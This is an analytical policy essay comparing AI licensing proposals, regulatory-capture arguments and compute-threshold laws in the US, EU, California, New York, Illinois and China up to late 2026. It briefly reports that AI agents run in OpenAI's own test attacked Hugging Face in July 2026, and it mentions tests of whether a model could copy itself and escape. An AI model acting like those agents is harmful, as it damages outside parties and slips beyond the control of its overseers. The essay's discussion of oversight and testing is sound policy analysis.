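The Senate sent S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, listed no later action. Ted Cruz, who had blocked Blumenthal and Hawley's Section 230 bill in 2023, chaired the committee.

The Hugging Face attack gave them a new argument. In a letter reported by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* on 15 September, they asked congressional leaders for a vote on the bill. They wrote that recent attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" left no doubt about the damage agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

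The example only partly supports the bill. OpenAI was running the agents in its own test, so the ban on deployment would not have applied. The duty to take part in government testing could have applied if the models had used more than 10^26 operations. Government testers might then have noticed the agents' behavior beforehand, but they could only have recommended precautions.

Neither the House leadership nor the White House wanted to act. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election, and warned against smothering American innovation. President Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax. Wider bipartisan talks in the Senate had also stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

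By then Hawley was putting more of his effort into liability. At a hearing on 30 September, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he said that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence and that it was time to hold the companies accountable instead of talking about the end of the world. His bill would have the Energy Department advise Congress on whether it does threaten humanity's existence.

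If S. 2938 lapses with the old Congress in January 2027, the senators could reintroduce it in a Senate where Democrats hold at least 56 seats (Lau, Frame et al., 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes there, so the Democrats would need up to four Republicans, and Hawley would presumably be one. Cruz might be persuadable too. He will no longer chair the Commerce Committee, but he said in late November that he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

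## Would licensing have protected the largest companies?

Hawley had doubted regulatory agencies before he proposed one. On 16 May 2023, at the hearing where Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for licences, he said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. He suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. By July he was discussing licences with Blumenthal, but he told Axios he did not want "some hugely onerous regime that only the major corporate players can comply with". Start-up founders, investors and publishers of open-weight models feared that licensing would create such a regime, and some thought OpenAI was counting on it.

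### How a licence can keep competitors out

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or its rules serve the regulated firms rather than the public. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries often want regulation because a government can do things for companies that they cannot do for themselves, such as shutting out newcomers.

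American road haulage is a standard example of licensing that protected existing companies. From 1935 a trucking company needed a certificate from the Interstate Commerce Commission, and companies already serving a route could object to a new competitor. Congress loosened the rules in 1980, and the number of licensed carriers more than doubled within ten years. At the May hearing, Senator Peter Welch cited the same commission, which Congress had created in 1887 to restrain the railways, as a precedent for an AI agency.

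The AI proposals were milder. Miotti wanted a single international institution to build the largest models, but the other proposals would not have limited the number of licences or let OpenAI object to a rival's application.

A licence can still favour large companies without anyone intending it. They can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over more sales. Officials who write safety standards tend to start from what the leading companies already do, so those companies can comply at little cost. If officials lack experts of their own, they have to ask the industry what is dangerous and what is practical. In Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’*, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, described the result as capture "where companies pick and choose what they want to be held accountable for".

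The hearing gave a small example of that dependence. Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he was proposing. Altman said he loved his job but offered to recommend qualified people. He also offered to send senators a list of dangerous abilities he thought officials should test for. Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, warned that companies would "run circles around" any new agency that lacked money and scientists.

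### A $2 million licence

If meeting the conditions of a licence cost $2 million in tests, security and legal work, whatever the size of the model, it would add 2% to the cost of one developer's $100 million training run and 40% to the cost of another's $5 million run.

| Rule | Developer spending $100 million | Developer spending $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer needs a licence | $2 million, or 2 per cent of the budget | $2 million, or 40 per cent of the budget |
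| Only runs costing more than $50 million need a licence | $2 million, or 2 per cent of the budget | Nothing |

Requiring every developer to have a licence may lead a small developer to give up, because it would need $7 million to do $5 million of training. With a threshold, only the large developer would pay for a licence.

The 2023 proposals differed greatly in how they would have treated small developers. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a developer with $5 million could buy about 7 × 10^24 FLOP for a training run. Anderljung and colleagues' suggested exemption below 10^26 FLOP would have covered this developer. CAIP's 2024 bill would probably have made it register and test its model every month, and Miotti's proposal would have banned the run.

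A threshold can also discourage growth. On these figures, a developer that raised its spending from $49 million to $51 million would pay $2 million for a licence on top of the $2 million of extra training. *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, an Americans for Prosperity article from the week of the hearing, made this objection. But the licence would cost the growing company less than 4 per cent of its budget, which would hardly stop it if it thought it could overtake OpenAI.

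Delay could cost much more. The start-up in the earlier example would pay about $690,000 a day to rent 16,000 chips, or about $41 million if they stood idle for the 60 days that CAIP's bill allowed for a decision. It could apply before renting the chips, but it would still lose two months. A company like Microsoft could rent its idle chips to other customers while it waited. A high threshold spares small developers this problem, but it does not help a well-funded challenger whose model is large enough to need a licence.

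### Altman and Microsoft

In his written testimony on 16 May, as quoted by Vice, Altman asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements", and registration alone would have been a much lighter duty. Under questioning he went further, telling Kennedy that he would create an agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards, such as a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts.

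When Senator Jon Ossoff asked what would bring a model under the rules, Altman said that compute was the easiest trigger and that officials would have to adjust the threshold. He preferred to base the rules on a model's abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were meant for future systems, not existing ones. He told Welch that "the regulatory pressure should be on us" and on Google, and that small start-ups and open-source projects needed room to work.

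OpenAI had a clear commercial interest. It sold ChatGPT subscriptions and access to the most capable model on the market, and Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in it. Altman told Kennedy that he held no equity himself. When Senator Cory Booker asked about the concentration of power, Altman said that only a few companies would be able to build leading models anyway, and that this had dangers but also meant there would be fewer companies to watch. That argument could appeal both to people worried about catastrophe and to people hoping for a cartel.

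Blumenthal praised Altman to reporters as "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. But Alex Ratner, chief executive of the start-up Snorkel AI, told AIwire that the proposal was "self-serving, designed to reserve AI for a chosen few like OpenAI" (*Altman’s Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response*, 2023). Florian Douetteau, who ran the software company Dataiku, supported the proposal but thought it would be hard to keep licences up to date with the technology.

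Altman tried to clarify his position within a week, writing on Twitter that regulatory capture was bad and that governments should leave models below the threshold alone. On 22 May he and two colleagues published *Governance of superintelligence*, which said companies and open-source projects should be able to develop models below a significant threshold without licences or audits. That answered the worry about small developers, but a company trying to build something better than GPT-4 would still have needed permission.

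Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, published on 25 May, proposed a new agency to license "highly capable" models. Axios reported that the company favoured using compute to decide which models needed a licence until researchers could measure abilities better. Microsoft also wanted the operators of data centres that run such models to hold licences. It owned one of the world's largest cloud businesses and could have met the conditions more easily than a small cloud company. The blueprint could therefore have given Microsoft an advantage in both AI models and cloud computing.

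### The companies on the other side

The largest companies did not agree with one another. The table gives the main public positions from 2023.

| Who | When | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Sam Altman) | 16 May | For licences above a threshold | Sold access to the leading closed model |
| Microsoft | 25 May | For licences for highly capable models and their data centres | Investor in OpenAI; cloud provider |
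| IBM | May and July | Against a new agency; called licensing an obstacle | Sold AI to businesses, including open models |
| Google | June and July | Against a single AI agency | Competed with OpenAI; already dealt with many regulators |
| Stability AI (Ben Brooks) | July | Hesitant about licences | Published open models |
| Andreessen Horowitz (Marc Andreessen) | July | Against | Invested in AI start-ups; Andreessen was on Meta's board |
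| Andrew Ng | October | Against | Ran a fund that builds AI start-ups |
| Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun | October | Against | Meta published its Llama models' parameters |

IBM's Christina Montgomery told the May hearing that existing regulators should oversee particular uses of AI, though she conceded that some tools might need licences. In July IBM advised the White House science office to make "every agency" an AI agency and called licensing "an enormous obstacle". Google told the Commerce Department in June that it preferred existing regulators, advised by the government's standards institute, to a "Department of AI". In July two Google DeepMind employees co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, so one company could have people on both sides of the debate.

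Andreessen thought the large companies were exploiting other people's sincere fears. He used an old comparison with Prohibition, which Baptists wanted because they thought alcohol sinful and bootleggers welcomed because they sold it illegally. "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel," he said, as reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’* (Confino, 2023). His firm would not say which companies he meant. He also believed they wanted protection from open-source models. Meta, on whose board he sat, was about to release one for commercial use.

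Andreessen's evidence was the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. He said that the banks' lawyers and lobbyists had shaped it and that the same huge banks still dominated. But they had dominated before the act too, and its strictest rules applied only to banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised that figure to $250 billion, after lobbying by medium-sized banks. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, collapsed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. In that case the damage came from weakening a rule, a different kind of capture from the one he described.

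Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of trying to capture the industry. He argued that if people like Bengio and Hinton succeeded in frightening governments, a few companies would control AI.

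Licensing also drew two objections largely unrelated to market share. Americans for Prosperity, a group founded by the Koch brothers that campaigns against most business regulation, warned that a government could use licences to punish opinions. It asked whether the conservative search engine Tusk would get a licence for its chatbot. Brooks, of Stability AI, said that a developer who publishes a model cannot know how everyone will use it, so could never give a licensing office the assurances that OpenAI could.

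Most of these positions matched the speaker's business interests. Companies that sold closed models to the public wanted licences, and companies that published models or invested in start-ups did not. The clearest exception is Google, which sold closed models but resisted some part of licensing. IBM and Meta's chief scientist also resisted some part of it, so the charge that "big tech" wanted licensing was at most partly right, though it was a reasonable suspicion about OpenAI and Microsoft.

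### Howard's argument about power

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, was more concerned with who would have full use of the technology than with which company would make the most money. He began the essay as a review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Yonadav Shavit, a co-author of that paper, helped him strengthen the criticism.

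Howard argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will do no harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. If a regulator demanded such a guarantee, he reasoned, the public could use the model only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The developer's staff would still have the complete model, which they could study, retrain and use without restrictions, including to build the next model faster than outsiders could. If AI became extremely powerful, this small group would gain an advantage over everyone else, including the government supervising it. A licensing board that decided who could join the group might become the most powerful body in the world.

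He considered two cases. If AI stops improving before it becomes overwhelming, licences would be unnecessary and would cause some regulatory capture, which he thought society could live with. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licences would concentrate that power. Thieves, spies and ambitious managers would all try to get the full models, and he thought history suggests that such inequality of power ends in violence.

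Open-weight frontier models could not exist under this system, because anyone can retrain a published model to remove its safeguards. Howard wanted regulators to focus on how AI is used instead. Developers would have to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and the riskiest connections would need a safety check first. He hoped that a large community of experts with full access to the best models would find threats and defend against them.

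Kapoor and Narayanan also warned of the practical dangers of relying on the same model in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. Thousands of applications already depended on one OpenAI model, so a single security flaw could affect them all. If every employer screened candidates with the same model, a person who scored poorly might get no interviews anywhere.

Howard's strongest argument is about unequal access, because a licence to release a model only through a restricted service leaves the developer as the only one with the full model. But this inequality has appeared without licences. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's parameters, and in September 2026 it gave GPT-6 Astra first to a limited group of organisations. Howard also estimated that hundreds of companies could afford to train a full model, which undercuts the claim that only a few would have one.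 If so, licensing with no limit on the number of licences need not produce a monopoly, although the public would still lack access to the full models.

His claim that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it, has held up poorly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in OpenAI's own test. If a test counts as use, rules on use would have to cover testing by the developer, and he wanted to avoid regulating development.

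### The funders

In October 2023 Politico published an investigation by Brendan Bordelon, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which suggested that the safety groups had financial ties to the companies they wanted to license. Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. One of its founders, Holden Karnofsky, had sat on OpenAI's board and was married to Anthropic's president. Critics in the article said that the network's priorities, including licensing, would help the leading companies. Howard had made a similar point about *Frontier AI Regulation*, connecting many of its authors with OpenAI, Google or organisations funded by their investors.

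Readers of a policy paper should know about these connections, but the connections do not show that the funders wanted licences in order to enrich the companies. People who feared powerful AI had funded safety research for years, and some had also founded or financed the laboratories, so the same fear could explain both the grants and the proposals.

Later events fit that explanation better than the commercial one. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a California AI safety bill co-sponsored by an affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a group Open Philanthropy had funded. CAIP ran out of money in 2025. If the leading companies or their investors had expected to profit from the permits it proposed, they could have kept it open cheaply.

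### What could have limited the advantage

Supporters of licensing had several answers to the charge of protectionism. The simplest was a high threshold, as in the $2 million example, and both Altman and Microsoft endorsed one. DeepSeek's V3, later trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, fell far below the exemption threshold that Anderljung and colleagues suggested, so an equally efficient start-up could have competed without a licence. But such a threshold would also leave challengers' models unexamined, and lowering it to improve safety would strengthen the protectionist objection.

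CAIP's bill exempted existing systems, so OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 when the law took effect, while a newcomer with an equally good model would have had to apply for a permit. The advantage would have lasted only until OpenAI wanted to release a better model, which would also have needed a permit.

A government can also subsidise newcomers. In 2023 the FDA charged about $3.2 million to review an application for a new drug with clinical data, but waived the fee for a small company's first application. An AI office could do the same, or pay for a small developer's tests. This would remove the small developer's cost disadvantage in the example, but would not shorten the wait.

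Hiring independent staff is harder. Britain's AI Safety Institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at Google DeepMind and earlier at OpenAI, to lead its research. A rule like CAIP's three-year bar on senior staff from frontier companies would have excluded him, and few people outside the companies had comparable experience. Paying staff well helps but requires funding, which may come from the regulated companies. Fees from drug companies now cover about two-thirds of the FDA's drug-review budget, which gives the agency a reason to keep them satisfied.

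The most persuasive argument that it would not have is that some of the proposals would have hurt the leading companies most. Under Miotti's ceiling OpenAI could not have trained another GPT-4, and CAIP's judges could have refused to allow one. A company seeking protection from competitors would not normally ask for a law that could stop its main product. This argument works for Miotti's and CAIP's proposals but is weaker for *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had several authors who worked for the companies and left open whether any developer would ever need a licence.

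### The evidence on capture

In *Protection without Capture* (2004), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has long studied the FDA, modelled a regulator that learns about products over time and fears that approving a bad one will damage its reputation. Even if it is honest, such a regulator can favour established companies because it knows more about them and needs less time to decide. Quick approvals for OpenAI would therefore not have proved that OpenAI controlled the agency, though the harm to a start-up would have been the same.

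Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a demanding test for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). A critic has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended and caused this. Nobody could meet that test for AI licences in 2023, because there was no law to examine. The critics were predicting capture, and their best evidence was how agencies had behaved in other industries.

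That evidence is mixed. The FDA has often stood up to companies, most famously in 1960 and 1961, when its reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide despite repeated pressure from the American distributor. But deadlines meant to prevent slow approval have drawbacks. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved just before the FDA's deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, CAIP's 60-day limit might have reduced the burden on start-ups but also reduced safety.

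In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell concluded that drug-style approval would fit frontier models poorly if governments simply copied it, partly because the product is hard to define and nobody can reliably estimate how likely the harms are. They recommended learning from lighter rules and better tests first. Carpenter's work therefore gives little support to the idea that approval always serves incumbents, or to licensing AI immediately.

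Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that neglected some problems for the sake of others. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive capture", in which an industry weakens regulation instead of using it to keep others out. Fifteen of the experts described companies influencing policy by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academics. The interviews record only the opinions of a small group, but they do not suggest that over-strict licensing was the main fear.

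The companies' later lobbying looks more like corrosive capture. *Time* reported in June 2023, while Altman was touring capitals calling for regulation, that OpenAI had already lobbied European officials for lighter treatment under the AI Act. Paul Barrett, of New York University, told Axios in July that companies would find fault with every specific proposal. In 2024 OpenAI opposed the Californian bill, saying that Congress should act instead. In March 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in exchange for voluntary co-operation with federal testers. Its reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024.

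By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). When Senator Ted Cruz asked him about requiring government approval in advance, Altman said it would be "disastrous". In 2023 Andreessen had accused large companies of wanting a cartel. In August 2025 his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation.

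Altman may have meant what he said in 2023 and later adapted to a government that disliked regulation. Or OpenAI may have wanted credit for asking for licences without expecting Congress to agree. It is harder to believe that the company planned to use licences to shut out competitors, since it dropped the idea while competition from DeepSeek and others was increasing. The prediction that licensing would produce regulatory capture remains untested, but the companies found it easier to influence policy without licences.

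Accusations of regulatory capture continued after the licensing proposal had faded. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" for supporting state laws. Amodei replied that California's new law, which Anthropic had backed, spared companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Altman had made the same argument in 2023, but with a threshold based on capability instead of revenue.

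### Hawley's refusal

In September 2026 several company leaders were again warning of disaster and asking for regulation, and OpenAI had published its own blueprint for federal rules. On 29 September, executives signed voluntary safety commitments at a meeting with the president. At a Senate hearing the next day, MeriTalk reported, Hawley objected to proposals that he said would exempt the companies from antitrust law, let them work together and give them a part in writing the regulations. "No to them colluding any further," he said.

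Strict antitrust enforcement is reasonable here, because an agreement among the leading developers to slow down could also be an agreement to limit competition. But if each company fears that its rivals will keep developing, co-ordination may be the only way to get a pause without a law. A government could reduce the risk to competition by approving a specific agreement with an end date, and by having officials rather than the companies decide who must join. Keeping the companies out of the drafting entirely would be harder, since they hold most of the information about what their models can do.

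Hawley's alternative, which he put to Altman in 2023, is to make it easier to sue AI companies. This does not depend on an agency that companies might capture, but larger companies would still have an advantage. A $2 million legal defence would burden the small developer in the example as much as a $2 million licence, and exempting developers below a threshold is harder to justify when someone has already been harmed. When Hawley first raised the idea, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus told him that it would "make a lot of lawyers wealthy" and that a case could take ten years or more. OpenAI could more easily afford to wait that long for a verdict than most of its competitors.

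## Which of these designs became law?

By late 2026 several governments had passed laws triggered by a compute threshold, and nearly all of them require developers to disclose, assess and report. No American or European law requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of rules in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that the most demanding state bills failed, while milder ones that resembled what companies already did became law.

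### Reporting above a compute threshold

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, made the 10^26 FLOP figure a legal reporting threshold. Companies training a model with more compute than that, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, how it was protected against theft, who held the parameters and how the model performed in safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Anyone with a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, had to report where it was.

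This was close to the registration that Anthropic had proposed in June 2023, and officials likewise could not refuse a training run. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, under which a company that wilfully withholds such information risks a fine of up to $10,000, and a person risks up to a year in prison. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch places clearly above 10^26, came out the following month.

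The order is no longer in force, but other legislation drew on its threshold. According to CSIS, most state bills copied it, and it was a reference point for the Europeans negotiating the AI Act, who chose a figure ten times lower. Under that act, which became law in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk.

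California, New York and Illinois followed with disclosure laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Illinois's SB 315 also requires developers to hire outside evaluators, a requirement that legislators in California and New York had removed from their bills.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
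|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for biological models | Report training runs, security and test results | Fine or prison under the Defense Production Act | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation; lighter duties from about 10^23 | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
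| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with the main duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan; report on new models; report incidents, usually within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
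| Illinois SB 315 | A high compute threshold, as in the other state laws | As in California, plus compulsory outside evaluation | Evaluators as well as developers can face penalties | Approved in 2026 |

The final version of the New York act also requires large frontier developers to file disclosure statements with a state office.

The American laws apply to very few companies. In May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP (two from xAI, plus OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The Epoch estimate given earlier puts GPT-4.5 below 10^26, which would leave only xAI above it. These are outsiders' guesses, and the true number may be higher because California counts the compute used to refine a model after its first training run.

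The start-up that rents 16,000 chips for 90 days could train a model with up to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The full EU duties would apply if it sold the model there. In California it would have to publish a report on the model but not a safety plan, because its revenue is too low. DeepSeek's V3, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, is below all the main thresholds.

The penalties differ even more than the triggers. The European Union could fine a company with $20 billion in turnover $600 million. California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million, about what the start-up would pay for a day and a half of chip rental.

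### Checks on cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal grew out of an order Trump signed in his last days in office in 2021, and Biden's order added the part about AI training.

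The rule was narrower than Egan and Heim's scheme because it would not have required checks on American customers renting the same chips. The department had not finalized it when Biden left office, and Trump's revocation of Order 14110 removed the instruction behind the rule's AI provisions.

Officials later returned to the problem through export controls. On 16 November 2026 the department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to Lau and colleagues. The rule followed reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation for smuggling, had close links to Nvidia's chief executive. Members of Congress also wanted to add the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to confirm where exported chips are, to the annual defence bill. Confirming location is a small part of what Shavit and the Future of Life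 Institute had wanted chips to do, and it would not show officials what a chip's owner is training.

### California's conditions on training

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, came closest to the advocates' 2023 designs. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million, and some cheaper models made by further training an existing one. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft of the model and the ability to shut it down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year.

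The bill also included a know-your-customer rule, which would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model and to be able to cut off their access.

Developers would have decided for themselves whether they met the conditions, without prior approval from any official, and the state attorney general could have sued those that got it wrong. If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the compute used in training, or 30 per cent for a later violation. For a $100 million model, the maximum first fine would have been $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53. The start-up in the example, which spent about $62 million on compute, would have been exempt.

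Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold and adds a revenue test that excludes more developers. The two bills differ mainly in what they require of companies above the threshold, so his stated reason cannot fully explain the veto.

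Victims gained little from these measures. The state laws let officials collect fines for disclosure failures but do not create the strict liability that the Future of Life Institute and CAIP wanted. Europe has gone further with ordinary product law. A 2024 directive requires member states to treat software, including AI, as a product, for anything sold after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective but need not prove carelessness, and a court may presume the defect if the technology makes proof too difficult. Only individuals can claim, so the directive would not help the water companies in the earlier example. The Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

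### Permission to train or release

China comes closest to requiring a licence. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. In practice, regulators test a model's answers before it can launch, and by the end of 2024 they had listed 302 approved services. The tests focus mainly on banned content, above all political content, and the rule does not cover training or models a company uses only internally. This is a release licence of the kind Anderljung and colleagues described, but it addresses a different danger.

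In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the unpublished parameters of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to most countries. In May, two days before companies were due to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

The question returned in April 2026, when Anthropic decided against a general release of its Mythos model because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. The White House considered requiring government review before release, but the order it issued in June made review voluntary. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing.

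About ten days after the June order, the government used export law to bar people who were not US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS. The administration had rejected licensing, but it restricted both models without the published criteria or appeals that a licensing law would normally contain.

By then five companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, test models before release. Anthropic could still have released Mythos regardless of what others wanted. CSIS uses the case to argue that only a binding rule can guarantee such restraint, since another company might have chosen to release the model.

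### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It combines reporting, registration, audits and an emergency brake. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, it would regulate developers in tiers.

Anyone who has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A developer that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development would also have to publish a safety plan, be audited annually and be listed in a public register. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would have to hire an "independent verification organisation" to continuously assess whether its precautions were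 good enough.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), only these assessors would need a licence. They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed tests to a new under secretary of commerce. An assessor could lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer and recommended a fix.

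Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers this the most promising federal proposal so far because it avoids fixing technical standards in law. The bill responds to the old complaint that officials lack the expertise to examine models. But developers would still choose and pay their own assessors, an arrangement that made factory inspectors less truthful in the trials Guha and colleagues cited. The bill tries to offset this with conflict-of-interest rules and an annual report to Congress on the assessors' independence.

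The assessor could not stop a release itself, but if it found an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Imminent means present or impending, and catastrophic means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only if the secretary made a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

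CAIP's 2024 bill would have made the developer show that a model was safe before training it, whereas the FRONTIER Act would make the secretary justify stopping it. The difference matters most when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, because that act would let the developer go ahead while a licence requirement would not. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe was imminent.

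Covering internal use is an improvement on the senators' testing bill, which would not have stopped OpenAI from running its agents in a test. But the July attack on Hugging Face probably fell well short of the bill's definition of a catastrophe, so the secretary might have been unable to stop it and only been able to read the incident report afterwards.

The under secretary must review the thresholds every two years and take account of better algorithms, but may only raise the thresholds, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower them.

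### Other proposals to stop a model

The Senate draft reported in September would have gone further than the FRONTIER Act. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relied on Reuters, negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on developers and to let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. A company could have challenged a decision to block its model in federal court. The senators had not agreed how much power the government should have or who would run the tests, and they published no text.

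OpenAI's own proposal was weaker. Its June blueprint asked Congress to require that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI would recommend precautions but would have no power "to approve or block deployments". If it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Three years earlier, Altman had asked senators for an agency that could grant and revoke licences. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces the blueprint and criticises it section by section.

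Khan mainly objected that this evaluation would restrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. She suggested giving the agency a limited extension when it ran late, instead of granting automatic permission. The blueprint would also have cancelled state laws on the same risks, and she warned that Congress might do that before the federal tests existed, leaving neither set of rules in effect.

Anthropic was more willing to let the government intervene, at least at first. Khan describes its June framework as a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a release. By November the company had given members of Congress a draft bill that narrowed this power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of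 mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

| Proposal | Trigger | Could the government stop a model? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for bigger spenders | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | In two House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Senate draft | The most capable models | Yes, by blocking release | No published text; talks stalled |
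| OpenAI blueprint | The most capable models, undefined | No | Company proposal |
| Anthropic draft bill | Very large models, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending a year | Only through a federal judge | Private draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million of compute and $500 million earned from the system | Yes, after a serious incident | In a House committee |
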